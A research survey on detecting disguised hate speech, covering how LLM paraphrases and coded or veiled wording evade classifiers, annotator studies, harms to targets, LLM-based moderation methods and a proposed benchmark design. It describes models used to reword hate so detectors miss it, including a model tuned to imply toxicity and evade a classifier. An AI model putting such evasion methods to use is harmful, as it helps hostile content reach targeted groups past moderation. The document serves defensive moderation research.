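| OpenAI Moderation | 93.9% | 44.4% | 42% |
| TweetHate | 83.3% | 39.1% | 33% |

For Perspective, the last column is 0.824 × 0.348 ≈ 0.29. Multiplying the two rates is valid only if the second covers just the paraphrases that got past the detector. The paper doesn't state this, but it seems likely, because the researchers sampled 30 texts and none of the three rates can be a fraction of 30. The rates match 8 of 23, 12 of 27 and 9 of 23, and those totals are close to the number of successful evasions expected among 30 texts.

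So roughly three in ten paraphrases both evaded Perspective and kept the original hostility, far below the 82.4% rate. Because the second rate is based on only 23 texts, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 45%. In many of the remaining cases, Perspective may have correctly classified the paraphrase as harmless.

The paraphrases also scored lower on an automatic measure of similarity in meaning, where 1 means identical. They scored between 0.54 and 0.59 against their originals, while texts in which the researchers had changed only letters or single words scored between 0.79 and 0.92. Those smaller changes also evaded the detectors most of the time, and 71% to 100% of the sampled texts stayed equally hateful. The others lost the hate mainly because the changes affected too many of the words naming the group, words that detectors rely on heavily but readers also need.

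The paraphrase result probably understates what a user could get today. BLOOMZ-3B, with 3 billion parameters, is far weaker than current models, which are much better at changing a text's wording while keeping its meaning. The researchers also told it only to reword the text and keep its meaning, not to hide anything. Much of the lost hostility may therefore reflect the model's weakness more than any limit on disguise.

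### What annotators could still recognise

SoftHateBench used a stronger model and aimed to keep the hostile conclusion intact. To test whether it did, Su and colleagues sampled 500 cases and gave three trained annotators all three soft versions of each. A version passed a check if at least two annotators accepted it.

| Version | Readers can infer a hostile position | Readers can identify the group | The argument is coherent |
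|---|---|---|---|
| Plain argument | 85.0% | 99.8% | 81.0% |
| Coded group name | 76.0% | 75.6% | 78.8% |
| Veiled hostility | 64.0% | 68.0% | 73.0% |

Even the plain arguments fell short, although annotators had screened them before they entered the benchmark. When the group was given a coded name, readers could not recognise it in about a quarter of cases. For example, a reader may take a complaint about "the families from across the river" as a remark about traffic.

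These rates could be higher than they would be for ordinary readers. The annotators had to consider the unstated premise and the hostile conclusion to judge whether the argument was coherent. If they could see both while judging the text, they knew what to look for, whereas someone scrolling past would see only the post.

A perfect detector would therefore score below 100% on this benchmark. It would flag only the posts whose hostility a reader could infer, which the annotators judged to be about 64% of the veiled posts. The benchmark would count its correct decisions not to flag the other 36% as misses.

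The detectors' recall may also be higher on the 64% of veiled posts that annotators accepted as valid. If every veiled post they flagged was valid, average recall would rise from 21.2% to 33% (21.2 ÷ 64), and GPT-5 mini's from 49.8% to 78%. These are upper limits, since some of the flagged posts were surely not valid. The average detector therefore missed at least two thirds of the veiled posts whose hostility people could recognise.

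The disguise also affected detectors more than people. From the plain arguments to the veiled posts, the share that annotators accepted fell by a quarter, while the detectors' average recall fell by half. A model that writes well can evidently find wordings that many readers understand but most detectors miss.

Two further checks support the benchmark's quality. On an even mix of 500 hateful and harmless texts, the annotators' majority verdict matched the intended label 85.7% of the time, and most disagreements were over the subtlest texts. The researchers also mixed 155 generated posts with 155 real examples of soft hate from X. Annotators could tell them apart only 57.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

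### Messages meant for only some readers

Judging a disguised post by how many annotators understand it makes sense only if the writer wants everyone to understand it. Fillies and colleagues explicitly assume this, since they have in mind people who want the widest possible reach. For someone writing for 500 forum members, the disguise works if those members understand the post and everyone else takes it literally. The writer can then deny having meant anything by it.

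Researchers call such a message a dog whistle, which *From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns* (2023) describes as an expression with two audiences. The out-group recognises only the words, while the in-group also recognises the kind of person who uses them and so works out the coded meaning. For example, most voters may think a councillor who promises to protect "old-town values" is talking about architecture. Voters who know that the Velmari live in the new town may take it as a remark against the Velmari, even though the councillor never mentioned them.

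A Swedish survey shows how few readers may understand a disguised message. In *Distributional properties of political dogwhistle representations in Swedish BERT*, Hertzberg, Sayeed and colleagues (2022) sampled 1,000 members of the public and asked them to replace the suspected dog whistle in each of five sentences with what they thought it "really" meant. The share of answers that gave the in-group meaning ranged from about 13% for the Swedish word for "enrich" to about 35% for "remigration". These are percentages of distinct answers, so the percentages of people may differ somewhat.

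A majority vote would miss most messages of this kind. If a third of readers understand a post, at least two of three randomly chosen readers will understand it only about a quarter of the time. If one in eight understands it, that falls to about 4%. Trained annotators know more than random readers, but they may not know what members of a particular forum know. The 64% figure for veiled posts may therefore leave out some that a hostile audience would have understood.

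How much this objection matters depends on where the wording came from. In SoftHateBench, a language model invented the indirect references, so no community had already learned them, though readers with strong prejudices might still guess which group was meant more easily than the annotators did. The same goes for the inept paraphrases in HateBench, which had often lost their hostility altogether. The objection is much stronger when a user asks a model to write with terms that a community already shares, because its members will recognise what annotators miss.

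The audience can also grow. In *Who leads?*, Boholm, Rettenegger and colleagues compared two Swedish forums, Flashback and Familjeliv. Flashback has the stronger anti-immigrant undertone, and dog whistles appeared there before they appeared on Familjeliv. The researchers did not find the reverse. In the model, β rises as more people learn an expression. A phrase that only a few hundred people understand this year may have a much wider audience next year, so a moderator who dismisses it as incomprehensible will need to check again.

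Identifying words from an extremist group's private vocabulary normally takes experts, and *IYKYK* (2025) examines whether language models can do it instead. A detector that recognizes the vocabulary might correctly flag a post that general annotators call harmless, but a test based on their labels would count this as a false alarm.

### Whether deniability works

Experiments on political messages suggest that a veiled signal can reach its audience while giving less offence. *White by Another Name?* reports four experiments with 4,307 Christian adults in the United States. After reading about bias against Christians, White participants perceived more bias against White people, but Black participants did not. In a later experiment, White Christians thought a politician concerned about anti-Christian bias would be more willing to fight for White people. They also found this politician less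 offensive. The signal in these experiments was loyalty to one group, which is quite different from hostility toward another.

A veiled message may also influence people outside its expected audience. In Talking Points Memo, a researcher describes two experiments in which subtle racial cues changed white Americans' views on welfare and gun control. The effect was most consistent among liberals with above-average racial resentment. If some of them never noticed the cue, asking annotators whether they can infer a hostile position will miss part of the message's effect.

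Some audiences accept hateful messages without disguise. In *When are Explicit Racial Appeals Accepted?*, Christiani (2021) builds on evidence that white Americans no longer reject openly negative racial appeals as they once did, and tests whether feeling threatened makes them more accepting. A writer with an audience like that gains little from being able to deny the message's meaning to readers, but still has to get the post past the platform's detector.

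### Effects on targets and bystanders

Even if fewer people understand a disguised post, it may not do proportionately less harm. *Exposure to hate in online and traditional media*, a 2025 systematic review, linked exposure to hate with more negative attitudes toward others, more interpersonal violence and greater psychological distress. Its evidence on attitudes includes eight experiments, which makes a causal effect more likely. These findings concern hateful content in general, so they don't show whether disguised hate is as damaging as open hate.

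The closest evidence on the harm of indirect hostility comes from research on discrimination. *Not So Subtle* (Jones, Peddie and colleagues, 2016) combined earlier studies and found that subtle and overt discrimination were related to outcomes for their targets about equally strongly. *Discrimination and Gender*, a 2026 review of reviews, cites a later meta-analysis in which subtle discrimination had the strongest effect on mental health. Jones and colleagues' findings are correlations, and being passed over at work for years is quite different from reading one post, but the findings make it hard to assume that hostility is harmless because it is indirect.

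Uncertainty may be part of the harm. *The cost of doubt* examines what psychologists call attributional ambiguity, in which a person has a bad experience but can't be sure that discrimination caused it. A Velmari reader of the padlock sentence is in this position, because the neighbour may have meant the insult or may have been worried about burglars. The reader has no obvious way to find out or to complain.

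*Implicit Belittlements Call for Implicit Measures*, which studied condescending stereotypes of young people, argues that targets often detect a subtle stereotype but fear that others will think they are overreacting. They may therefore keep quiet, so a platform that receives few reports about a veiled post can't conclude that few people understood it.

Pabian showed 633 adults aged 18 to 25 examples of online hate speech with and without a moral excuse. The excuse made no difference to how offensive they found the posts or whether they intended to intervene as bystanders. Participants who shared the targeted characteristic found the posts more offensive and were more willing to intervene. The hate speech was still recognisable with the excuse attached, so the result applies better to a thin disclaimer than to a post whose hostility is entirely implied.

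When bystanders miss the meaning, the target may be worse off. According to *Too civil to care?*, targets of online hate speech tend to interpret others' silence as agreement. A bystander who sees only the literal meaning of a veiled post about the Velmari has no reason to object to it, but a Velmari reader who understands the post can't tell that silence from approval.

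## Moderation methods that recover the implied claim

A Velmari reader understands the padlock sentence by inferring that its writer thinks the Velmari steal. Some moderation methods try to make software draw the same inference, while others try to detect that a sentence is disguised without working out what it implies.

### Writing out the claim before judging it

The most direct method has two steps. First, a model reads the post and states in plain words the implied claim, meaning the hostile statement a reader is led to infer. The same model or another then judges the post and the claim together. For the padlock sentence, the judge would also receive "the Velmari steal", which is much easier to recognise as hostile.

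Su and colleagues tested only the judging step. They had built SoftHateBench from structured arguments using the Argumentum Model of Topics, so they already had the unstated premise and maxim behind every text. They gave three small open models the text alone, the text with its premise, or the text with both premise and maxim. Recall rose for all three models on every soft version, with the largest gains on veiled hostility. Qwen3 4B caught 23.0% of the veiled posts from the text alone, 92.4% with the premise, and 94.2% with both premise and maxim. The researchers conclude that models miss soft hate mainly because they fail to infer the unstated reasoning, and that they can recognise the hostility when given that reasoning.

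However, the premise already states most of what the model is supposed to infer. In the letter about school places, the premise would be that the Velmari are taking places from the town's own pupils, which is openly hostile and names the group that a veiled post avoids naming. Qwen3 4B caught 93.5% of the openly hateful originals, almost the same share as it caught with the premise, so it may have flagged the premise and hardly used the post. Su and colleagues did not test this by giving the model the premise without the post, and they also left out harmless texts. Their result therefore shows that the model recognises a hostile claim that someone else has written down, but leaves open whether it can find such a claim itself.

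A model that writes its own premises can miss the hostile premise in a veiled post or read one into a harmless post. Suppose it finds the right premise for 40% of veiled posts and flags 92.4% of those. It would catch about 37% of all veiled posts, plus any others it would have caught anyway. If it also reads the hostile premise into one in five letters from head teachers who only want another classroom, and flags those at the same rate, it would wrongly flag about 18% of the letters. The 40% and the one in five are invented, and a platform would need to measure both rates before using the method.

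So far, there is little evidence that models find the premise unaided. GPT-OSS-20B could have worked out the premise in its reasoning, yet it caught only 10.7% of the veiled posts. The other general models had less opportunity to do so because they were told to return a verdict without an explanation. Asking them to state the claim first might help. An older experiment by Wen and colleagues has the same weakness as the premise test, since Davinci003 recognised toxic replies it had previously missed, but only after the researchers added their own written analysis to its instructions.

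The idea of writing out implied claims goes back to *Social Bias Frames* (2020), in which Sap and colleagues had annotators put into plain words what a post implied about a group. Developers can use such statements to train a detector that never has to write one. Muhamad and Sari (2026), in *Aligning Implied Statements for Implicit Hate Speech Generalizability*, do this with encoder classifiers. An encoder turns a text into a list of numbers, which works like a position on a map. Their training uses three texts at a time: a post, its implied statement, and a third text that is easy to confuse with the statement. The usual training rule for such triplets is to reduce

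loss = max(0, d(post, statement) − d(post, third text) + m)

where d is the distance between two texts and m is the margin by which the right statement should be closer. Suppose the padlock sentence is 0.6 from "the Velmari steal" and 0.8 from "the Velmari are noisy", with a margin of 0.5. The loss is 0.3, so training keeps pulling the post toward the first statement and away from the second. Muhamad and Sari concentrate on near misses of this kind, in which the right statement is already closer but not by enough.

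In reported tests, the method often beats standard training of a similar type when the classifier is tested on a different collection from the one it learned from. This matters for detecting disguised hate speech because a classifier that has learned only the wording of its training posts will do badly on new ones. The classifier is as fast as any other encoder, but it returns only a score, so a reviewer can't see which claim it associated with the post.

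*Sledgehammer or Scalpel?* (2026) tries to reserve compute-intensive inference for posts that need it. The system sorts posts into those that can be judged on their surface meaning, those with a hidden target, and those that lack context, then sends each kind to a matching module. On average it runs much faster than other methods that use large language models. However, the sorting could misroute soft hate. A courteous letter about school places looks complete as it stands, so the system might send it to the module that does the least inference.

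### Moderators that read a written policy

The operator of an LLM moderator can change what counts as a violation by editing its written policy, and could add a rule that covers implied claims. Some developers now train models specifically to apply such policies.

One method is CoPE, a model with 9 billion parameters from the company Zentropi. Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) trained it on the same posts under policies that contradict each other. A strict policy might ban every slight against a group, while a permissive one bans only violent threats, so a rude remark about the Velmari breaks the strict policy but not the permissive one. A model that has only learned what hate speech usually looks like will misjudge the remark under one of the policies, so it has to apply the policy it is given to get both right.

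This works only if each policy gives a clear answer. The developers therefore had another language model reword each policy, labelled the same posts under both wordings, and examined the posts whose labels differed. They revised the policy until the two sets of labels matched with an F1 above 0.9. They also avoided criteria that require subjective interpretation, such as inferring what an author intended. This keeps the training labels consistent, but recognising insinuation often requires such interpretation. A rule against implied hostility might never reach the required agreement, because careful annotators often disagree about implicit hate.

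On a hate speech test prepared by CoPE's developers, CoPE scored an F1 of 0.91 and GPT-4o scored 0.87. On Ethos, a public dataset that the developers did not prepare, both scored 0.84, and the guard models Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma scored 0.83 and 0.82.

The model card for its 2026 successor, Zentropi's *CoPE-B-A4B*, has more recent comparisons. The results below are for hate speech, on a new Zentropi test set with policies the CoPE models had not seen in training.

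| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.78 | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| CoPE-B | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Gemma 4 26B, from which Zentropi made CoPE-B | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.74 | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| The first CoPE | 0.71 | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.68 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 0.56 | 0.98 | 0.71 |
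| Llama Guard 4 12B | 0.56 | 0.87 | 0.68 |

Special training raised F1 only slightly over the general models that CoPE-B and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b were built from, by one point and two points respectively. The older guard models, which have built-in categories of harm, were far less precise.

Two models in the table, GPT-5 mini and gpt-oss-20b, were also tested on SoftHateBench. GPT-5 mini caught 99% of the hateful texts in Zentropi's test but only half of the veiled posts in SoftHateBench. For gpt-oss-20b, the figures were 91% and about 11%. Zentropi's test therefore probably contains little veiled hostility, and a good score on it doesn't show that a model can detect disguised hate. ROOST, a non-profit that supports open safety tools, notes that developers lack reliable benchmarks for safety models, and that models accepting any policy are especially hard to compare.

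In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, two open models that reason about a policy before giving a verdict. Both scored an F1 of 82.9% on OpenAI's public moderation dataset from 2022, compared with 79.8% for GPT-5 with reasoning, according to OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard*. On the company's much harder internal test with multiple policies, the larger model reached 46.3% accuracy and GPT-5 reached 43.2%, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly*. OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples can still do better than these models.

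### Policy readers on real posts

Most of these tests use collections with far more hate speech than a platform normally has. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) gave models the written policy of the social network Bluesky and tested them on 4,000 Bluesky posts, many with images. They drew 1,000 of the posts at random, and only 2.7% of those broke the rules. The table shows results on the random posts for every kind of violation, including pornography and self-harm.

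| System | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Gemma 4 | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| Llama 4 | 0.30 | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| Llama Guard 4, given Bluesky's policy | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Bluesky's own moderation | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.22 |

The general models found far more violations than Bluesky had, but nearly half the posts flagged by Gemini, the most precise model, were not violations. Llama Guard 4 did worse than Llama 4, the general model it came from, even with Bluesky's policy in its instructions. The scores seem to depend on only 24 harmful posts, since every recall in the table is a multiple of 1/24. Gemini found 16 of the 24, which gives a 95% confidence interval for its recall of about 47% to 82%.

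The models were more accurate when given detailed rules instead of bare definitions of each label. They flagged roughly half as many posts, and F1 rose by up to a quarter. It is unclear whether this applies to hate speech, because the models had only a definition and Bluesky's general principles for the "intolerance" label. Human moderators at Bluesky assign that label, and Bluesky doesn't publish the rules they follow. The detailed rules in the test came from the company whose software labels Bluesky's sexual, graphic and self-harm content.

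Vague rules also cause errors. In *Would it stay up?*, Karg applied CoPE to 29 versions of nine platforms' hate speech rules. Under Snapchat's short ban on content that "demeans, defames, or promotes discrimination", the model removed statements criticising immigration policy, with up to 79% confidence, although Karg had written them as examples that should stay up. Asking the model about two possible penalties at once also changed its answers, so Karg asked about each one separately.

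Cost limits how many posts a platform can check this way. Running Gemini on all 4,000 posts cost Majumdar and colleagues between $26 and $49, depending on how much of the policy they included. Perspective once handled 500 million requests a day. At the lower price, that many would cost more than $3 million a day, although posts without images would be cheaper. Gemma 4, which they ran themselves, processed about 49 posts a minute with the full policy and 61 with only the label definitions.

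CoPE keeps costs down by returning a single digit, 1 for a violation and 0 for none. The first version takes under 200 milliseconds per post on a data-centre graphics card. That may be too slow to check posts before they appear, since Chakrabarti and colleagues put the limit for real-time filtering at 100 milliseconds. With only a digit, a reviewer also sees neither the implied claim nor the reason the post broke the rules. Models that reason first can write out both, but they may write hundreds or thousands of words and word fragments for each decision. More reasoning seems to help a little with hate speech. In Zentropi's test, gpt-oss-20b scored 0.78 with low reasoning effort and 0.82 at the default setting.

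A platform can save money by running a fast classifier on everything and a slower model only on what the classifier selects. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* describes such a system for subjects like biology and self-harm, and says that safety reasoning has taken up to 16% of total computing power in some recent launches. This works badly for disguised hate if the fast classifier looks for hostility. If it selects 21% of veiled posts, the average recall in SoftHateBench, and the slower model catches 90% of those, together they catch only 19% of all veiled posts. Selecting posts by subject, as OpenAI does, would avoid much of this loss, but it would send the slower model many ordinary posts about migration or school places.

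### A list of disguises in the instructions

A moderator can also be given a description of how people disguise meaning. Firoozfar and colleagues added their taxonomy of 11 kinds of coded wording to the instructions for three language models, which had to decide whether a post contained coded wording and mark the relevant words. They compared this with instructions that had no taxonomy and with four earlier taxonomies. Every version included the same four examples.

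The researchers used the 2,000 TikTok and Bluesky posts they had labelled, 44.8% of which contained coded wording. They also tried the unadapted taxonomy on 800 Chinese Google Maps reviews that another team had collected and labelled. The table gives F1 averaged over both classes.

| Posts and model | No taxonomy | Best earlier taxonomy | New taxonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, GPT-5.4 | 0.771 | 0.796 | 0.839 |
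| English, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.816 | 0.817 | 0.830 |
| English, DeepSeek V4 | 0.790 | 0.800 | 0.822 |
| Chinese, GPT-5.4 | 0.496 | 0.626 | 0.672 |
| Chinese, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.708 | 0.767 | 0.807 |
| Chinese, DeepSeek V4 | 0.443 | 0.559 | 0.567 |

With the taxonomy, GPT-5.4 gave about 116 more correct answers out of 2,000 on the English posts, and Sonnet gave about 20 more. The gains were larger in Chinese, which is encouraging because Firoozfar and colleagues had developed the taxonomy partly on posts from the same platforms as their English test.

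An incomplete taxonomy can make detection worse. Two of the earlier taxonomies lowered GPT-5.4's F1 to about 0.75, below its score with no taxonomy. Removing any one of the 11 classes from the new taxonomy also lowered the score, by 1.5 to 3.1 points. One possible reason is that a model treats the taxonomy as complete and overlooks anything missing from it. A platform that adopts one would then have to keep it up to date.

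The taxonomy also made GPT-5.4 mark more words that had no coded meaning. Precision for the marked words fell from 0.791 to 0.707, while recall rose from 0.483 to 0.623. The researchers suggest using it for initial screening and warn against automatically removing posts based on its results.

Their test measures whether a model notices coded wording, not whether the post is hateful, so flagging a survivor's post that uses "unalive" counts as a correct detection. Recall for metaphors rose from 73% to 93%, but only 45 posts contained one. Soft hate can avoid all 11 classes. The letter about school places, for example, has no hidden words to decode.

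### Retraining on disguised examples

An encoder classifier can learn from disguised posts if someone labels enough of them. In 2023, Wen and colleagues added 4,000 toxic replies to BAD, the older set of conversations with chatbots, and trained a small classifier on the combined data. Half of the added replies came from GPT-3.5 and half from the LLaMA model they had trained to imply toxicity. The table shows recall on toxic replies.

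| Classifier | BAD | GPT-3.5's replies | The LLaMA model's replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on BAD alone | 75.2% | 35.9% | 9.8% |
| Davinci003, without extra training | 70.6% | 41.5% | 37.2% |
| Trained on BAD and GPT-3.5's replies | 76.3% | 80.1% | 71.6% |
| Trained on BAD and both kinds of reply | 78.2% | 82.3% | 78.7% |

The classifier trained on GPT-3.5's replies also caught 71.6% of the LLaMA model's, none of which it had trained on. This is limited evidence that the gain carries over to new disguises, because the LLaMA model had first learned to write such replies by copying GPT-3.5, and both models answered remarks from the same set of conversations. The improvement over the 9.8% baseline also looks larger than it would for most detectors, because the researchers had tuned the LLaMA model specifically to evade the BAD classifier.

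The table leaves out false positives, which could be a serious problem. Wen and colleagues describe the 4,000 added replies as toxic. If the training data contained no harmless replies from the same two models, the classifier may have learned to treat their fluent style as a sign of toxicity. It would then score well on this test but also flag many harmless posts that people had polished with a language model.

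The classifier trained on ToxiGen better shows how detection performs on unfamiliar obfuscation. It missed three quarters of GPT-3.5's toxic replies, even though its training data was also implicit, machine-generated hostility. This was partly because some of the replies concerned subjects that its training data didn't cover.

For *Learning from the Worst* (2021), Vidgen and colleagues had people write texts to fool a classifier, retrained it on those texts, and repeated the process over several rounds. HateRoBERTa, which comes from this project, caught only 12.3% of SoftHateBench's plain arguments. Training against human adversaries had evidently not prepared it for hostility in the form of an argument.

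Retraining therefore seems to work well for disguises that resemble the new examples and poorly for the rest. It suits a platform that keeps seeing the same style of post, which moderators can label in bulk, but it protects less against a user who can ask a language model for a different style each time.

### Looking up coded terms

To recognize that a post about "the lamplighters" may refer to the Velmari, a moderator needs to know that one forum uses the name that way, which reasoning alone can't reveal. A platform could keep a glossary of coded terms, search it for words in the post, and give the moderator any matching entries. An entry shows a possible second meaning, and the moderator still has to decide whether the writer intended it.

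The first step is to find the coded terms. Software can look for words that appear in the same contexts as known terms, or that a community uses differently from everyone else. If forum members write about lamplighters "moving in" and "taking over", they are using the word more like the name of a group than of a trade. Firoozfar and colleagues note that such methods usually need some known terms to start from and search only a limited subject or collection.

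They also tried two simple versions on their English posts. The version that measured how similar words were to known terms labelled 51.5% of the posts correctly, less than the 55.2% that answering "not coded" every time would have scored. The other version, which mapped how words relate to each other, reached 58.6%. All three language models scored at least 78.5%, even without the taxonomy. Language models may therefore be better at spotting candidate terms, with people confirming what each term means.

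Retrieval can also make a moderator worse. For each new Bluesky post, Majumdar and colleagues looked up the ten most similar past violations under every label and gave them to the models as examples. The models then flagged too many posts, especially as "rude", probably in part because all the similar examples were violations. The ten safe examples came from a separate collection of posts by news media, universities and other organisations, so the models had no similar but harmless post to compare with. For the same reason, a glossary entry for "lamplighters" should include posts about actual lamplighters.

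Typical examples worked better than similar ones. With the most representative violations under each label as examples, Gemini's F1 was 0.59, almost the same as with the written policy. But the examples made labelling 2.7 times as expensive for Gemini and 32 times as expensive for GPT-5.6.

No glossary can cover a reference that a language model invented for a single post, such as "the families from across the river", so the moderator has to interpret it from context alone. Glossary entries also go out of date, so each should have a date and the name of the community that uses the term.

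### The methods side by side

| Method | Input | Output | Measured gain | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing out the implied claim | Post | Claim and verdict | Recall on veiled posts from 23.0% to 92.4%, when researchers supplied the premise | The model may miss the claim or read one into a harmless post |
| Training on implied statements | Post | Score | Often better results on unfamiliar collections | A reviewer can't see the claim |
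| Reading a written policy | Policy and post | Verdict, sometimes with reasons | F1 of 0.60 on random Bluesky posts, against 0.22 for Bluesky's own moderation | Vague rules, high cost and little evidence on veiled hate |
| Listing disguises in the instructions | Taxonomy and post | Coded words, if any | F1 from 0.771 to 0.839 for GPT-5.4 | Finds harmless codes too, and misses plain arguments |
| Retraining on disguised examples | Post | Score | Recall on GPT-3.5's toxic replies from 35.9% to 82.3% | Gains may not extend to new kinds of disguise |
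| Looking up coded terms | Post and glossary | Possible second meanings | None for a glossary; similar past violations made models flag too much | New codes and one-off references |

The gains cannot be compared because each comes from a different test, and some concern coded wording or general toxicity. Lookup and the taxonomy help with hidden words, while an argument such as the letter about school places requires a model that can work out the implied claim. A platform could combine the methods by giving the glossary entries to a model that reads the policy, and having it state the implied claim before its verdict. This would be expensive and could combine the methods' false alarms, so the combination needs a stricter test than any of the methods has had so far.

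### A test with unseen disguises and harmless twins

Such a test can take its hostile texts from existing collections, so no one has to generate new ones. It should pair each one with a harmless text that shares its subject, tone and most of its facts. The head teacher's request for another classroom is a better match for the hostile letter than SoftHateBench's friendly texts would be, because it differs from the letter only in the unstated steps.

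1. Write the policy first, and decide whether it covers implied claims. Otherwise a detector that follows the policy may appear to fail.
2. Show each text to several readers who have not seen its source or its intended label, and ask what it implies. Keep a hostile text only if enough of them arrive at the same claim. For coded terms, use readers who know the community.
3. Keep whole kinds of disguise out of development. If the developers tune the detector on metaphors and coded names, test it on arguments and irony. Hold back some target groups and some source models as well. Firoozfar and colleagues applied this principle to the simple classifiers in their study by keeping posts with the same source keyword together, so that no keyword appeared in both training and testing.
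4. Fix the instructions, glossary and thresholds before anyone runs the test.
5. Run the detector on the pairs and on a random sample of ordinary posts. The pairs show whether it can tell hostility from a similar harmless text, and the random sample shows how often it would flag everyday posts.
6. For methods that write out a claim, compare the verdict on the post alone, on the post with the model's own claim, and on the post with a claim written by a person. Do the same for the harmless twins, using the hostile claim in the last condition. If the detector flags the twins as readily as the hostile texts, it is judging the claim and ignoring the post.
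7. Record the time and cost per post, including any reasoning.

The main score should be the share of pairs in which the detector flags the hostile text and passes its twin. Suppose there are 200 pairs. One detector flags 150 of the hostile texts but also flags the twins of 90 of those, so it gets 60 pairs right. Another flags 110 hostile texts and the twins of 8 of those, so it gets 102 right. The first detector has higher recall, 75% against 55%, but it mostly reacts to the subject of the letter. A detector that flags everything gets no pairs right, and one that guesses at random gets about a quarter.

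The number of texts matters as much as their quality. With 24 hostile texts, a measured recall of 67% has a 95% interval of about 47% to 82%. With 400, a recall of 60% would be accurate to within about 5 points. False-positive rates need larger samples because they are usually low. For example, 20 false alarms in 1,000 harmless posts give a 95% interval of about 1.3% to 3.1%. On a platform with 10 million harmless posts a day, that range corresponds to between 130,000 and 310,000 wrongful flags daily.

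## Evidence beyond the single post

The bots running GPT-4chan published 15,000 posts in a day on a 4chan board where open racism is common, so their wording did not stand out. *‘This breaches every principle of human research ethics’* (Mellor, 2022) describes how users still noticed the flood of posts and started threads to work out who was behind it. Some suspected a government agent or a team. Empty posts eventually exposed the bots, because the model had learned to copy people who posted only a picture but couldn't attach pictures. Ten bots sharing 15,000 posts would each publish about one a minute, day and night, and a platform could detect that rate without reading any of the posts.

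Shen and colleagues point to three custom chatbots in OpenAI's store that they consider designed to generate hate speech, including the one called "Hate". In all these cases a model wrote the hate speech, but there is no sign that anyone asked it to hide the hostility.

### Hate made with AI and hate coded by people

More recent evidence comes from *AI-Generated Antisemitism* (2026) by CyberWell, a non-profit that monitors antisemitism online. The 307 posts it covers were published between January 2025 and February 2026, nearly all after May 2025, and together drew over 30 million views. Most appeared on TikTok, Instagram and YouTube, so they are better evidence about AI video and images than about text. The post counts below are calculated from CyberWell's percentages.

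| Platform | Posts | Share removed |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 110 | 88.2% |
| Facebook and Instagram | 115 | 67% |
| YouTube | 57 | 28.1% |
| X | 25 | 20% |
| All | 307 | 63.5% |

The platforms removed 87.3% of the posts that called for, justified or celebrated violence, and about 52% of the rest. According to CyberWell, the posts that stayed up were typically implicit, relying on coded language, mockery, stereotypes or a label such as "satire". This fits detector tests, in which recall falls as the hostility becomes less explicit.

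The X sample has only 25 posts, so the 95% confidence interval for its removal rate runs from about 9% to 39%, and the data can't show whether X or YouTube removes a smaller share. Meta, TikTok and YouTube recognise CyberWell as a trusted flagger, or source of reports. It reported at least one widely copied song for removal, so the removal rates partly reflect its own work. CyberWell searched with keywords and detection software before analysts checked the results, so the most heavily disguised posts are probably missing.

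People also code hate without help from a model. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Lexical laundering* (2026) traces how antisemitic slang from 4chan reaches mainstream feeds. A term keeps its original meaning for insiders, but that meaning becomes easier to deny as the term spreads, and new terms appear faster than blocklists can catch them. In *Coded Hate*, the Anti-Defamation League, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, describes a similar use of innocuous phrases, symbols and numbers. In VOX-Pol's *Use of Coded Language by Far-Right Extremists Online* (2025), Gentile and Gomez O'Keefe examined the comments under one TikTok video from a British newspaper, which had 70 million views, and found far-right codes made of emojis, numbers and symbols.

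### How often people ask a model for the disguise

None of this monitoring can show whether anyone asked a model to disguise hate, because CyberWell sees only the finished post. A coded joke in an AI video may have come from the user, the model or an older meme. The companies that run the models see the requests, and they publish reports on accounts they have banned.

The clearest case of hate in those reports is in OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026). A group of accounts that probably originated in China requested large batches of short Chinese comments, some of which amplified anti-Jewish tropes. The users specified the number of comments, a character limit and a colloquial tone. OpenAI does not describe any request to hide the hostility, so this is a case of AI-generated hate rather than evidence of obfuscation.

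OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes the closest case to a request to disguise hate speech. A network defending an alleged Russian cult leader arrested in Argentina explicitly asked, in some prompts, for content that would meet Meta's guidelines. These users wanted text that would survive moderation, but the text praised the man or attacked the courts and a magazine, which isn't hate speech. The request is also ambiguous, since a careful advertiser might ask for the same thing.

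The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* describes a scam network that asked ChatGPT to leave out long dashes, which many readers take as a sign of AI writing. Leaving them out disguises who wrote the text but doesn't obscure its meaning.

There is little direct evidence, outside research, of people asking a model to disguise hate. This does not show that the practice is rare, because AI companies' misuse reports concentrate on organised operations. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers seven areas of harm, including influence operations, surveillance and fraud, but not hate speech. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) concerns accounts that promoted a self-described expert community. Someone who asks for one courteous letter about Velmari families and posts it once would probably not be investigated.

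### Threads, accounts and timing

When a platform can't tell what a sentence means, the context may help. "How lovely, another Velmari bakery" reads as praise under a restaurant review and as hostility under a post complaining about Velmari shops. Moderators can also learn both a coded term and its meaning from a thread. Gentile and Gomez O'Keefe found commenters explaining to others how to use such a term correctly. But a detector needs to be tested on threads before a platform relies on this context, because the chat assistants that Zeng and colleagues tested objected less to explicit hate when milder remarks came first.

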